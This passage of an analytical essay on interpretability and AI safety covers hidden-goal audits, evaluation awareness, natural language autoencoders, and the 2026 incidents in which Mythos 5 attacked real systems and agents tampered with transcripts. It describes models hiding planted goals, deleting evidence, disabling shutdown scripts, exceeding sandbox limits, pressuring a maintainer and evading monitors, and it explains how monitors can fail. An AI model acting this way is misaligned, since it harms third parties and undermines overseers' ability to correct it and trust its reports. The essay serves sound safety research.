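If a lack of money is holding the field back, understanding should grow roughly in proportion to funding. A funder could test this by agreeing on a list of 50 behaviours to explain, doubling the budgets of some qualified teams chosen at random, and having outsiders test every team's predictions on new prompts. If the better-funded teams explained nearly twice as many behaviours, money was the bottleneck. If they produced twice as many circuit diagrams but their predictions were no better, the field needs new ideas more than new staff. Evidence that funders were rejecting many proposals that reviewers rated highly would also point to a shortage of money.

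The evidence so far is mixed. Google DeepMind's team gave up ambitious reverse-engineering even though it had compute and access to frontier models, which is hard to explain by a lack of money. Anthropic's change of priorities is more ambiguous. Lindsey says the team has put a lot of effort into investigating recent incidents, and a larger team might have done that while keeping more people on the long-term work.

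AI agents may soon provide a better test of the staffing explanation than any funder could afford, because they make research labour cheap even for teams with small budgets. If agents have traced 100,000 circuits by 2028 and researchers still can't predict what a new model will do in an untested situation, a shortage of staff was not the main cause of the delay.

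## What does looking inside a model add to testing its behaviour?

Partial understanding of a model is still useful if it uncovers problems that testers would otherwise miss. In 2025 Anthropic tested whether it does, using a model with the kind of planted fault that Amodei describes. Anthropic has since used interpretability methods on its own models before release and after serious incidents. This provides some evidence from practice, though nearly all of it comes from this one company.

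### The search for a planted goal

When companies train a chatbot, they often score its answers with a reward model, a separate network that imitates human ratings. The chatbot could learn to seek high scores even when that makes its answers worse for users. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues deliberately gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku this goal. They trained it on invented documents claiming that reward models have 52 odd preferences, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate and lower scores to answers that advise seeing a doctor. They then rewarded it for acting on 47 of these preferences. It started acting on the other five as well, which is good evidence that it had learned the general goal. The researchers also trained it to keep the goal secret.

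Four teams who knew none of this carried out an alignment audit, an investigation of whether a model has unwanted goals or tendencies:

| Team | Access | How the team found the goal | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, training data, sparse autoencoders | A feature for reward-model biases led to the invented documents | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights, training data, sparse autoencoders | Odd behaviours led to a similar feature | 31 |
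| 3 | Weights and training data, no autoencoders | Got the model to mention suspicious terms, which appeared in the documents | 10 |
| 4 | Conversations with the model only | Did not find it | Over 70 |

Team 1's time is weaker evidence for interpretability than it looks, because this part of the audit didn't really need an autoencoder. One researcher gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and inspected the features that became active. Marks and colleagues later put the same sentence into a simple search program that had no access to the model. One of the invented documents came up 20th, in a collection where only about one text in 10,000 was invented.

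The autoencoder did better when the researchers started from an example of the odd behaviour, such as a recipe with chocolate in it. Text search usually failed there, because a recipe looks nothing like an article about reward models, whereas the relevant feature was active on both. It was also active at the start of the model's reply in 96% of ordinary conversations, as if the model's picture of itself included the goal. (The researchers thought of checking this only after noticing the pattern.)

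Team 4's failure is probably better evidence for the value of training data than for the value of interpretability, because Team 3 had the weights but succeeded by only talking to the model and searching its data. Four teams of different sizes are also too few for a careful comparison. A goal that arose by accident, moreover, might not be spelled out in any document. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, released a replica of the model so that others can try their own methods on it.

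### The tests that Sonnet 4.5 recognised

Behavioural evaluations assume that a model acts the same way in a test as in real use. This assumption can fail if the model can tell the two apart, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the testing report published with the model in 2025, contains the best-known attempt to address this problem by examining a model's internals.

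One test consisted of 100 invented scenarios in which a model could gain something by misbehaving, for example by deleting evidence of its own misconduct. The earlier Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of them. Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none, but in over 80% it wrote that the situation looked like a test. Its conduct may have improved, or it may only have become better at spotting tests.

Testers could throw out every run in which the model mentions a test, but it may recognise a test without writing so. Anthropic's researchers therefore tried to suppress the recognition itself. They gave the model two short texts, one about an AI undergoing testing and one about an AI having a conversation, and subtracted the activations:

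v = h(testing) − h(conversation)

They then steered the model away from this direction at every token of the scenario:

h′ = h − αv

where α sets the strength. They did the same with three other pairs of texts and with ten autoencoder features for related ideas, such as fake or fictional content.

Suppressing any of these 14 directions made the model mention tests less often. The model still never misbehaved when some of them were suppressed. For most of the others, it misbehaved in 1–5% of scenarios, and the highest rate was 8–9%. As a control, the researchers suppressed ten random features equally strongly and saw no misbehaviour, so the result wasn't just an effect of disturbing the network.

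Anthropic points out that even the worst steered result stayed below Sonnet 4's 11%, but with only 100 scenarios, 8 or 9 cases are too close to 11 to tell apart. The worst result was the highest of 14, though, so it was probably inflated partly by luck. Two other tests give better evidence that the model had really improved. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, steering raised its misconduct from zero to a few per cent, compared with over 40% for Sonnet 4. In scenarios about financial crime, the rate stayed at zero.

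The steering may also have done more than reduce the model's recognition of the test. In one run the steered model deleted incriminating files without writing any reasoning about it, which is unusual even for a model that misbehaves, and Anthropic suspects that the steering may have impaired its thinking. The directions might also have partly represented the idea of behaving ethically. The 8% is therefore a poor estimate of how often Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves in real use. But it is strong evidence that the 0% depended partly on the model recognising the test, which would have been hard to establish by counting its actions.

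The problem soon came back with Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic declined to report full results from a set of extreme scenarios because the model so often recognised them as tests, according to the system card quoted by Willison, a programmer who writes about AI. In 2026 Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 mentions tests more than its predecessors, and that its internal representations largely separate tests from real use. This has so far had a modest effect on its behaviour.

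### Turning activations into text

To steer against evaluation awareness, researchers had to suspect it first. Natural language autoencoders, the newer tool that Anthropic used on Claude Opus 4.6, can suggest things that nobody thought to ask about. They work in four steps:

1. Researchers run the model on a text and save its activation at one token, from a layer about two-thirds of the way through.
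2. A copy of the model, called the verbaliser, receives this activation in place of a word in a fixed prompt. It writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
3. A second copy, the reconstructor, reads only the description and produces an activation.
4. A program measures how far this is from the original. Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that bring the two closer, and adjusts the reconstructor to make better use of them.

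The procedure doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable. The two copies could develop a code that reconstructs activations perfectly but that people can't understand. In some early experiments, the text did become garbled while the scores improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prevented this mainly by first training both copies on another Claude model's guesses about what a language model would be processing as it read a passage. They then checked for a hidden code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information must be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

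### What the descriptions revealed about Opus 4.6

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, a distressed user mentioned vodka and the model replied in Russian. The word "vodka" did not seem to cause the switch, because the descriptions referred to Russian before it appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed it to "champagne". In four other transcripts, each involving a different language, the descriptions also named the language well before the model switched. This made the researchers suspect that in some training examples, someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer. They searched for such examples and found them.

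That is probably the most useful result of the audit, because it led from a strange behaviour to a fault that the developer could check and repair. Another case began with behavioural testing. Researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. According to the descriptions, it had worked out the answer before using the tool. A circuit trace confirmed this and showed that the model relied more on its own answer than on the tool's. References to deception appeared only at the wrongly reported result, so the researchers doubted that the model had planned to mislead anyone.

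*Natural Language Autoencoders* (Fraser-Taliente et al., Anthropic, 2026) also measures evaluation awareness, meaning a model's suspicion that it is being tested. For each transcript, the researchers took 50 random tokens from the model's responses and had another model judge whether the description for any of them referred to a test. They found signs of awareness on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, in 16% of cases in a test of destructive behaviour while coding, and in under 1% of real conversations. Awareness exceeded 5% in ten of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never wrote that it suspected a test.

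These percentages depend on the method. If a description wrongly mentioned a test just once in 1,000 tokens, 50 tokens would give a false alarm in about 5% of transcripts:

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.049

The comparison with ordinary conversations is more informative, since false alarms should affect both. The measure also fell when the researchers rewrote test prompts to look more realistic. It rose when they steered the model towards the idea of a test and fell when they steered it away. This reasonably supports using the measure to compare tests, but it can't be used to determine how strongly a model suspects a test.

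It can also miss suspicions that the model writes down. In a scenario that gives the model a chance to blackmail an engineer, the descriptions indicated suspicion less often than Opus 4.6 wrote about being tested. The 50 tokens covered only a small part of each long response, and even the descriptions of tokens next to the written suspicion didn't mention it.

### Returning to the hidden goal

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also studied the model with the planted goal, this time using an AI agent as the investigator. In the hardest version, the agent had no access to the training data. It found the goal 12–15% of the time with natural language autoencoders and less than 3% of the time with other tools, including ordinary autoencoders.

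This result is clearer than the original audit's, because a search program has nothing to search when there is no data. The agent still failed in at least 85% of attempts, so the result doesn't show that the tool is reliable. Success also depended on which layer the descriptions came from. Those from just before the middle of the network mentioned reward models, while those from a later layer mentioned individual quirks but not the goal behind them. In a real audit, nobody would know in advance which layer to read. When the agent could search the documents used in the model's early training, plain search worked so well that the descriptions added nothing.

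### Descriptions that can't be checked

The verbaliser often gets details of the text wrong, as with the king who wasn't in the passage, and further training didn't reduce the rate of false claims. A claim that recurs over several tokens is more likely to be true, but that rule comes from statements that researchers can check against the text. The statements that matter for safety are about the model's reasoning, and researchers have nothing to check them against. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* gives the example of a description saying that a recipe is about dogs. The model is unlikely to have been computing that, but nobody can rule it out.

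The verbaliser is itself a language model, so it may add its own inferences to what the activation contains. A linear probe is too simple to do much of that. A model may also represent information that it can't put into words, such as the trigger for a hidden behaviour, and a simpler tool might still detect it.

The computation required also limits the method. Describing each activation takes 500 tokens, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take 5 million. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for much longer transcripts, so on long tasks investigators have to choose which parts to read.

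### Evidence from the 2026 incidents

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had attacked real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models' prompts said they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library, then used login details leaked by one of the systems that installed it. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly called the internet a simulation, and Anthropic at first concluded that it believed this. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) withdrew that conclusion and said the company shouldn't have based such strong claims on the model's own statements.

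Most of the evidence that changed Anthropic's view came from behavioural experiments. Researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the outputs it had received during the incident, one at a time and without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of them to come from real systems, whereas the model had clearly said so about 1% of the time during the incident. The researchers also replayed a point just before the model committed to publishing the package, adding signs that the internet was real. The model then wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from 11%, but it still went beyond the exercise about 45% of the time, as often as without the added signs. When a message told the model outright that it had reached the public internet, it always abandoned the original plan.

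The internal evidence supports the same conclusion but is much weaker. At 234 of its actions, Mythos 5 had explicitly called the environment simulated. For 44 of these (19%), natural language autoencoders described it as real. A second tool compared activations with those that usually come before a given word. It found signs of words like "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences calling the environment a simulation, versus 8.2% in comparable text.

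The 19% is hard to judge without knowing how often the same descriptions appear when an exercise really is simulated. In 4% of the model's answers to follow-up questions, the descriptions repeatedly referred to rationalisation, with phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". This result is also hard to interpret, because the model was writing an argument for continuing and the tool may just have been summarising the text. Anthropic calls these results inconclusive by themselves. It trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers more than its other methods, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them.

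Tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, revealed a second incident. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes how Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. No harm resulted. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs.

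Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the exercise in simulation, read the model's reasoning and asked it direct questions. The model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. That contradiction is more damning than any of Anthropic's readings of activations, and anyone who can run the model could look for it. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat such misconduct as important evidence even when the model has written that it is in a simulation.

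### When models write less of their reasoning down

These investigations relied heavily on written reasoning, and newer models such as Mythos 5.2 can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. When they do, testers can still see what the model did, but it is harder to tell an honest mistake from a deliberate choice.

An experiment in the Sonnet 4.5 system card suggests how much a monitor gains from reading a model's reasoning. The model was told to complete a harmful side task alongside an ordinary one without alarming a monitor, which was another Claude model. Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 1.5% of the time when the monitor could read its reasoning and 43% of the time when it could not. The best earlier model succeeded 31% of the time with its reasoning hidden. The setting is artificial because the model was instructed to misbehave, but a monitor would be in a similar position to the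 one denied the reasoning if a model no longer needed to write out its plans.

Written reasoning can also mislead the people and programs that read it. In Anthropic's tests, a new monitor that reads such reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, although it caught the others. Anthropic had already acknowledged in 2025 that it had no good test of whether a model's reasoning was faithful, because its old tests relied on types of misbehaviour that recent models rarely show. These weaknesses make internal methods more valuable, provided they catch what the other checks miss.

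### Adding an internal check to behavioural tests

Suppose that behavioural tests miss 20% of the problems in a model, and an internal check misses 50%. The share that gets past both is

P(both miss) = P(tests miss) × P(internal check misses, given that tests miss)

If the errors are independent, the internal check catches half of what the tests missed, and both miss 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%. But if every problem that the tests miss is also one that the internal check misses, the total stays at 20% and the internal check has added nothing. Out of 100 problems:

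| Problems missed by the tests | Of those, also missed by the internal check | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 10 (independent errors) | 10 |
| 20 | 16 | 16 |
| 20 | 20 (errors coincide) | 20 |

An internal check that misses half of all problems could therefore be very valuable or worthless, depending on which half it misses. Developers seldom know which half that is, because they don't have a full list of a model's problems.

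There is some evidence that reading a model's activations and testing its behaviour lead to different errors. In seven evaluations, descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations indicated awareness the model never put in writing, while in the blackmail scenario its written reasoning revealed more than the descriptions did. But the two methods share a weakness, because researchers usually read activations from the scenarios they use for behavioural tests. Before the July disclosures, Anthropic had never tested a model on a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and had no solution within its limits, so there were no activations from that situation to read.

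Internal methods can't yet clear a model of suspicion. Take a model with a 10% chance of having a hidden goal, and an audit that would find the goal 15% of the time, as the agent did at best without training data. If the audit finds nothing, and assuming that it never raises a false alarm, the chance of a hidden goal is still

(0.10 × 0.85) / (0.10 × 0.85 + 0.90) ≈ 8.6%

An audit that had access to the training data or used several methods would do better. A positive finding is much more useful than a negative one, at least when it leads to something people can verify, as it did with the mistranslated training examples.

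The most expressive internal tools also cannot cover everything a model does. To look for further incidents, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and had Claude read the 9.2 million that the search flagged. It found the four incidents it already knew about and nothing else as serious. Using internal tools to describe activations on that scale would be far too expensive, so for now investigators need a text search to choose which transcripts to examine with these tools.

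## Why have leading teams put complete understanding second?

The audits of Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 found real problems, although nobody involved could explain how either model works as a whole. Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which have two of the best-equipped interpretability teams, now prioritize partial tools like those used in the audits. Other researchers think partial tools will never be enough to make very capable AI safe.

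### Google DeepMind's pragmatic approach

In December 2025 Google DeepMind's team announced that over the past year it had moved from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to "pragmatic interpretability". Its projects now start with a problem that matters for developing AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work) safely. Such problems usually concern future models, so the researchers choose a proxy task, a stand-in that they can measure today. They try the simplest methods first, such as rewriting the prompt, reading the chain of thought, steering and probes, and build something more elaborate only if these fail.

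Success on a good proxy task would convince researchers that they had made progress on the real problem. The reconstruction score for sparse autoencoders was a poor target by this standard because nobody could say how a slightly better score would help, even though a perfect one would have been very valuable.

The team's example of trying easy methods first is a study of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model was solving maths problems in a computer terminal when it learned that asking for the next problem would shut it down before it had finished. It could also see the shutdown script, and sometimes disabled it, even after a request to allow the shutdown. The researchers investigated this apparent self-preservation by reading the model's chain of thought and changing its prompt, without looking at its activations. The chain of thought showed that the model was confused, because it couldn't both finish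 the problems and let itself be shut down. When the prompt said that shutdown came before everything else, the model always complied.

That result is convincing for Gemini, but it depended on the source of the confusion appearing in the model's written output. Palisade, a research group, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer prompt. Google DeepMind's researchers had no access to those models' internals and could only guess at the reason.

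Their main example in favour of white-box methods is steering Sonnet 4.5 to reduce its evaluation awareness. Behavioural tests no longer gave clear results, and a fairly crude intervention partly fixed this. Autoencoder features worked no better than the simpler directions, which was disappointing because one hope for autoencoders had been that they would provide cleaner directions for abstract ideas.

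The team also thinks that a readable structure accounts for the main features of a model's behaviour, and that a long tail of messy rules of thumb contributes to its performance. Researchers have made progress on the readable part and very little on the rest. If the team is right, partial understanding could stay useful for years while complete understanding remained far away. The team offers this as an interpretation of the field's record, and says its change of plan doesn't depend on it.

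The change also affects what the team hopes to prove. Explaining one bad action requires much less than showing that a model is safe, which would require confidence about everything it might do. If a model puts a security hole into monitoring software, its developers need to know whether it was scheming, meaning secretly working against them, or had misunderstood the task. Scheming would call for a serious response, while confusion might need only a better prompt. The team thinks interpretability is well suited to investigations like this, where researchers can gather evidence for and against a specific explanation.

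### Anthropic's new priorities

Lindsey's update of 3 December 2026 describes a similar move at Anthropic, where the team now concentrates on research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey mostly cites the company's need for such research. Anthropic has to catch misaligned behaviour (behaviour that goes against the developers' intentions) during training and in use, and find out what caused it. Reading a model's outputs and written reasoning may become less effective for this as more of the reasoning goes unwritten. After the attacks on real systems, the company also has to explain publicly why its models acted as they did.

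Two areas of basic science remain on the list. One is model cognition, which the team studies at several levels of detail instead of always starting from the smallest components. The other is generalisation, or how training on some cases affects behaviour in others. The model with the planted goal shows why this matters for safety, because it went beyond the preferences its trainers had rewarded. Anthropic wants to predict such effects before training a model.

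新浪网's *深度解读｜Anthropic可解释性研究转向* (2026), a Chinese-language analysis of the update, reports that Anthropic doesn't consider white-box monitoring, one of the practical tools, reliable enough to be a main line of defence. The company uses it to look for problems that other monitoring has missed.

The investigation of OpenAI's July 2026 incident, in which its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, gives some idea of the demand for interpretability. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, describes how researchers from Redwood Research and METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, spent six days at OpenAI working from about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. The agents had looked for ways to alter those transcripts, and METR found successful small-scale tampering in about 7% of the ones it evaluated. Henry searched METR's 91-page report and found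 no mention of activations or interpretability.

Henry blames this partly on the tools, and quotes Google DeepMind's admission that most techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", which involve long reasoning and complex environments. But METR also had no way to query the main model involved, and OpenAI told METR that its own researchers couldn't either. Better tools would not have helped unless someone had preserved access to the model or saved its activations at the time.

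Lindsey's group at Anthropic, which had five people in late 2025, tends to start with a puzzling behaviour and try whatever seems promising until it understands that behaviour. Lindsey uses measurable tasks mainly to check the finished explanation, and is wary of focusing on them too early. Google DeepMind's researchers, by contrast, aim to find out within about two weeks whether an idea shows any promise, and to drop it if not. They still consider Lindsey's group unusually successful, so a practical goal doesn't seem to require a strict timetable.

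### Could interpretability reliably catch a deceptive model?

In April 2025 Amodei wrote of the "tantalizing possibility" of understanding AI systems before they become overwhelmingly powerful. Neel Nanda, one of the researchers behind Google DeepMind's change of plan, replied in a personal capacity and argued against expecting too much from interpretability. He used to believe it was the only realistic way to get highly reliable protection from a deceptive AI, because a clever enough model can produce whatever answers its developers want to hear, but faking the computation behind those answers should be much harder.

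Nanda accepts that behaviour can mislead, but thinks people who make this argument hold interpretability to a lower standard. The reply has four steps:

1. Behavioural methods can't provide high reliability, because a model may recognise a test or pretend to obey.
2. Interpretability can't provide it either. Superposition and the errors in current tools leave too much unread, even if the model makes no attempt to hide anything.
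3. The problems with interpretability don't look easier to solve than the problems with behavioural methods.
4. Developers should therefore combine imperfect methods. Interpretability deserves a place among them because its mistakes may differ from those of the others.

Sonnet 4.5's tendency to recognise tests supports the first step. The second is also well supported, since autoencoders miss rare features and sometimes absorb one feature into another. The third is much less certain, because it compares two forecasts of future research. Nanda suspects that human researchers will never make interpretability truly reliable, but isn't very confident. A new way of training models, or AI systems that did the equivalent of thousands of years of research, could change that outlook.

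A lot also depends on what "highly reliable" means. Nanda tentatively suggests a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. Suppose a developer wants to show that a detector misses no more than one deceptive model in 1,000. If the true miss rate were exactly that, the chance of catching all of *n* test models would be 0.999ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher, the developer needs

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05

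which means testing at least 2,995 deceptive models without missing one. They would also have to be independent examples that resemble the models people are worried about. Researchers have nothing like this, so no detector can earn that degree of trust from its record alone, whether it reads outputs or activations.

An explanation might provide another route. Engineers can estimate the load a bridge will carry without watching 3,000 copies of it, because they have a theory of how bridges fail. If researchers knew what a network has to compute in order to deceive someone, they might be able to say where to look and what they couldn't have missed. Nobody has such a theory, but its potential use is a good reason to want more than a collection of partial tools. Nanda's argument gives more reason to doubt that the theory will arrive in time than to not want it.

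The other methods in Nanda's portfolio are mostly inventive behavioural ones. Researchers can edit a model's reasoning so that it appears to have concluded it isn't being tested, or put the same question to many copies that can't coordinate and look for inconsistencies. They can also set up honeypots, which are fake opportunities to misbehave. For the first very powerful systems, Nanda considered chain-of-thought monitoring a more obvious place to start than interpretability, reasoning that a model working at the limit of its ability would probably have to write down some intermediate steps.

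That last assumption looks weaker now than it did in 2025, because newer models can leave more of their reasoning unwritten. As a result, Nanda's portfolio is now a stronger argument for funding white-box methods. Those methods still don't have to be highly reliable to be worth having, and reading a model's written reasoning, one of the main alternatives, may be getting worse.

### Why some researchers still want the whole explanation

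One commenter on Google DeepMind's announcement complained that large parts of AI safety no longer aim at anything that could solve misalignment. In this commenter's view, researchers keep finding modest improvements that a company might adopt but make no progress on the central problem. Another commenter replied that most progress comes from modest improvements, and that they can greatly reduce the risk without anyone understanding intelligence from first principles.

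Researchers disagree partly about what kind of danger they face. Adding more imperfect monitors is a sensible way to deal with accidents, as long as the monitors' errors are largely independent. But a model that understood the monitors and planned around them would make them fail at the same time, and adding another of the same kind might achieve very little. How much modest improvements help in total therefore depends on how capable the model is and whether it is trying to evade the monitors, and researchers are still trying to find out both.

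Partial tools may also stop working when models change. Google DeepMind's researchers expect developers eventually to build models that reason in lists of numbers instead of words, since numbers can carry far more information. Chain-of-thought monitoring would then need some way to translate the numbers back into words. The researchers consider this problem extremely important but hard to study productively until someone knows what those models will look like.

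They answer the general worry by arguing that the first truly dangerous systems will probably resemble today's language models. They also doubt that basic research is much less likely to become obsolete. For researchers who want lasting results, they suggest topics that have stayed relevant across several designs, such as superposition. But ten months later, Cammarata argued that superposition had been the wrong explanation for the field's best-known example, so it isn't easy to tell in advance which topics will last.

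### Potts's replies to the sceptics

Potts gave a broader defence of the field in August 2025, answering the sceptics' claims one by one. Some sceptics regard AI as a branch of engineering that can do without theory, and Potts replies that epidemiologists need genetics and structural engineers need models of wind. A particular theory may well be wrong, but abandoning theory altogether is a bad long-term bet. Number theory, for example, once looked useless, but modern encryption came to depend on it.

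Potts disputes other sceptics' claim that interpretability hasn't improved the models. One of his examples is induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what came next. Their discovery helped researchers design better versions of a rival to the transformer. Potts also rejects the idea that more computing power will always beat insights from interpretability. Early transformers kept track of word order in a way that didn't extend well to long texts, and more computing power alone would not have fixed this. Researchers studied what the models were doing and devised methods that helped make today's very long inputs possible.

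These examples are good evidence that analysis is useful, but Potts defines interpretability broadly enough to include engineers' informal experiments, which few sceptics would object to. The dispute is about whether it is worth trying to reverse-engineer a network systematically, and the history of word-order methods doesn't settle that.

Potts conceded that interpretability still had no safety success story. In 2025 OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them far too readily. People noticed this from its behaviour, traced the cause by informal analysis, and fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the standing instructions. As far as is publicly known, nobody found a circuit responsible for it. The discovery of the mistranslated training examples behind Opus 4.6's language switching is probably close to what Potts was looking for, although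 researchers made it with a tool that only partly describes the model.

Potts also considers what someone should do if their livelihood depended on judging the risk from a model. Potts recommends relying on a massive amount of adversarial behavioural testing in the near term, while investing seriously in interpretability over the long term for when such testing stops working. Google DeepMind and Anthropic propose something similar, but Potts would put more emphasis on deep theory and advises the field to depend less on AI safety as its justification.

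### Who is still pursuing it?

The most optimistic case now comes from Goodfire. Cammarata thinks researchers can return to studying a network's own neurons and circuits directly, with AI agents running experiments on a large scale. According to *Media Monitor*, Cammarata was previously a pessimist but now reports similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3. This change of mind deserves attention because Cammarata helped start the field, but it doesn't show that anyone can explain a frontier model.

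By contrast, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center was objecting to Cammarata's account of how far the field has come when giving a tiny estimate of how much researchers understand. The estimate isn't an argument that the rest can't be understood or isn't worth understanding. Someone can want full understanding and still think the work has barely begun.

It is harder to tell whether OpenAI has put complete understanding second. Its interest in buying Goodfire, and Altman's interest in Cammarata's work, suggest that its leaders take the ambitious programme seriously. But Henry found no more mention of activations or interpretability in OpenAI's 51-page report on the July incident than in METR's. OpenAI might want to buy Goodfire because it hopes to understand its models completely, or because it needs help with the next investigation.

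### Impossible, or only too late?

Neither Google DeepMind nor Anthropic has shown that full understanding is impossible. Google DeepMind says it can't rule out success with more time and investment, and wants reverse-engineering to continue as one of several approaches. Anthropic needs to investigate incidents and monitor reasoning that models don't write out, and would need to just as urgently if full understanding were certain to arrive in 2040.

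The leading teams' shift to partial tools is poor evidence about whether complete understanding is feasible. A team that expects the most important decisions about AI to come within five years should make that shift whether a full explanation would take 15 years or can never be found. Outsiders therefore can't tell from the shift which of these the team believes, let alone which is true.

The evidence on whether a network can be completely understood is mixed. A larger autoencoder finds new concepts in the part of the activations that a smaller one failed to reconstruct. As Google DeepMind notes, this suggests that the missing part contains things the model represents that nobody had yet described, as well as interference from superposition. But Cammarata's retrained image classifier suggests that at least one network of reasonable size can be understood almost completely.

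A third possibility is that a complete account could exist but be of little use. If much of a model's skill comes from a long tail of messy rules, an account that included them all might be about as hard to read as the weights. In reply to a similar worry, Potts says researchers should look for better kinds of explanation. Physicists don't describe a gas by following each molecule, and perhaps the right theory of a network would also leave out most of the detail, in which case "complete" would be the wrong word for what the ambitious researchers want.

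Testing some of this on Cammarata's classifier would take relatively few resources. Outsiders could study the labelled network and predict its mistakes on unusual pictures, or rebuild whole layers by hand, as Olah and colleagues did with the curve detectors. If they failed, a shortage of time would be hard to blame, because Cammarata feels the network is mostly understood. The main obstacles for frontier models would more plausibly be size and the differences between pictures and language if they succeeded.

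Google DeepMind's researchers disagree among themselves about how many people should work on each approach, and they accept that undirected basic science may produce the biggest breakthroughs. They argue only that the next researcher to choose a project should probably choose a practical one, because most of their colleagues prefer basic science. Rough headcounts from 2025 support this argument, but it weakens as more teams follow their advice, and Anthropic's team has now partly done so.

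## Do laws and company safety rules rely on interpretability?

Lawmakers have so far regulated frontier AI mostly by requiring tests, published documents and outside checks. A developer can meet all of these requirements without explaining how its model works. Company safety frameworks rely mainly on the same kinds of evidence, although Anthropic also promises some mechanistic interpretability work in its framework.

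### What the laws require

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Main duties or promises |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 |
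| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts | Proposals in Congress | Submit to federal evaluations, with a regulator able to block dangerous models |
| White House Accord | Voluntary, signed in September 2026 | Set up internal safety teams and work with outside auditors or evaluators |
| EU AI Act | In force for general-purpose models | Evaluate the riskiest models, including by adversarial testing, reduce risks and report serious incidents |

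Among the federal proposals, the MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Those evaluators, like the auditors in Illinois, could use interpretability, but they could also do much of their work from transcripts.

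SB 53 has two requirements related to interpretability, but it doesn't require anyone to look inside a model. A large developer's framework must cover the risk that a model used within the company will get around the company's oversight. The developer must also tell the state if, outside a test designed to provoke this, a model deceives the developer to subvert its controls in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. Whether a model deceived the developer can depend on what the model represented at the time. Anthropic faced a similar question after the July incidents, when it stopped claiming that Mythos 5 had believed the internet was a simulation. The law lets developers decide what evidence to use.

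The EU's voluntary code of practice, published in 2025 to help companies comply with the AI Act, goes a little further by saying that evaluation teams should have adequate access to a model, which can include its activations. That access would let a team use white-box methods, but the code doesn't require it to produce an explanation.

### What the companies have promised

Anthropic once suggested that interpretability might become a condition for releasing very capable models. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, it wrote that the safety measures for a future class of models might require unsolved methods of assurance, such as using interpretability to "demonstrate mechanistically" that a model was unlikely to behave in certain catastrophic ways. This would probably have required the third grade of understanding, predicting behaviour in new situations.

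The current policy is less ambitious. It lists measures that Anthropic plans to complete by the time AI assistance has doubled the pace of AI progress. The relevant one, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, is to perform systematic alignment assessments "meaningfully incorporating mechanistic interpretability". The same measure includes adversarial exercises to test the auditing methods themselves. Readers could disagree about whether using a few probes would count as meaningful.

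Anthropic can also rewrite the policy. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, complained that the latest version abandoned unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when Anthropic can't give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defends the changes as necessary for flexibility.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, sets its thresholds by what a model can do, for example in biology or cyberattacks. OpenAI tests for those capabilities, then assesses whether its safeguards are strong enough. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also starts from dangerous capabilities. For models that might secretly undermine human control, Google DeepMind suggests automatically monitoring their written reasoning. It adds that models able to reason about undermining control where nobody can monitor them may need other protections,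 which researchers are still developing. White-box monitoring, which examines a model's internal computations, is an obvious candidate. The need for such protections becomes more pressing as models do more reasoning without writing it down.

### How Anthropic argues that hidden misalignment is unlikely

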